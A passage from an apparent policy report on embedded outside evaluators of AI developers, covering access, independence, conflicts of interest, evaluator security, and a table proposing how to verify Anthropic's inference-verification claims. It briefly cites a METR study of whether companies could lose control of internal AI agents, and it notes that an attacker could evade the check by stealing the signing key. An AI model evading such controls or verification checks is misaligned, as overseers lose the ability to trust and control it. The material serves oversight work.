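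With deeper access, METR therefore had a better basis for its judgement, but readers saw less of the evidence behind it. The same would probably happen with a security assessment, where the most informative evidence might be a list of ways to break into the developer's systems. Readers would have to rely on the evaluator's competence and independence.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for several independent evaluating organisations that have full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and do no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's right to redact is hard to reconcile with full editorial control, although no developer is likely to let outsiders publish its trade secrets.

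The condition about other business could matter for Accenture, a consulting company that Anthropic has also chosen as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps clients adopt AI, so it would have a conflict of interest if it earned much of its income from work involving Anthropic's models. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

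In its roadmap, Anthropic says a policy proposal due on 15 December 2026 will explain how governments can support deeper access for evaluators and protect their independence. As of early December, Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and had held early discussions with Hugging Face.

Evaluators who hold a developer's secrets can become targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A state that couldn't break into Anthropic might try the evaluator instead, so evaluators need strong security too.

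### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI announced its pilot with four outside assessors a month after Anthropic announced METR's access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the pilot falls short of Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pilot could fulfill the accord and still fall short of Altman's promise, since the accord seems to require less.

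OpenAI's planned attack test with Cathedral should provide more direct evidence about security than the pilot does. If OpenAI publishes the team's size, how long it had, the methods it could use and what it found, readers will learn more about its defences than they can from an audit certificate.

Google's clearest published example of outside review is its part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot that also included Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether the companies could lose control of AI agents they used internally. It said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. But this was a one-month assessment of misalignment, so it can't confirm Google DeepMind's 2025 claim to be at SL2. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, backed embedded evaluation in September,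 but the company doesn't appear to have announced an arrangement like METR's at Anthropic.

### Checking one milestone

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's specific claims and try to verify or disprove them. Apollo is concerned with misaligned models, but the method also suits security milestones. Anthropic's inference verification project would be a good test case because Anthropic made several distinct claims about the result.

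| What Anthropic reported | Evidence that would confirm it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| It achieved the goal in full | The unredacted goal, compared with the public one | Whether the goal was ambitious |
| It built a prototype by the deadline | Dated code and deployment records that the project team can't edit | Whether the prototype works |
| The prototype runs on production systems | Logs showing which live requests it handled | Whether it could handle all of them |
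| It checks that outputs come from particular weights | A blind test with altered weights | Whether a skilled attacker could evade it |
| Anthropic signs all its internal token traffic | A separate list of every internal system that runs models, matched against the signing records | Whether anyone checks the signatures |
| Signing revealed one rare, harmless fault | The incident record, and how staff ruled out an attack | How many faults it missed |

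For the blind test, an evaluator would load altered weights onto some isolated copies of the production servers without telling the project team which ones. The evaluator would then count how many altered copies the system caught and how often it raised a false alarm. If the system caught 50 out of 50, the evaluator could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 6% of similar changes.

An attacker might steal the key that signs the outputs instead of attacking the check itself. The evaluator would also need to know who can use that key, and have a separate team try to steal it or forge a signature. Matching the signing records against a separate list of servers matters because a forgotten server that signs nothing wouldn't appear in those records.

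A team with METR's level of access could probably collect most of this evidence if it included security specialists and Anthropic allowed the tests. The team could publish a verdict on each row and the results of the blind test without naming a server or explaining how Anthropic protects the key. As of early December, the only public evidence for any row appeared to be Anthropic's own log entry of 19 October.
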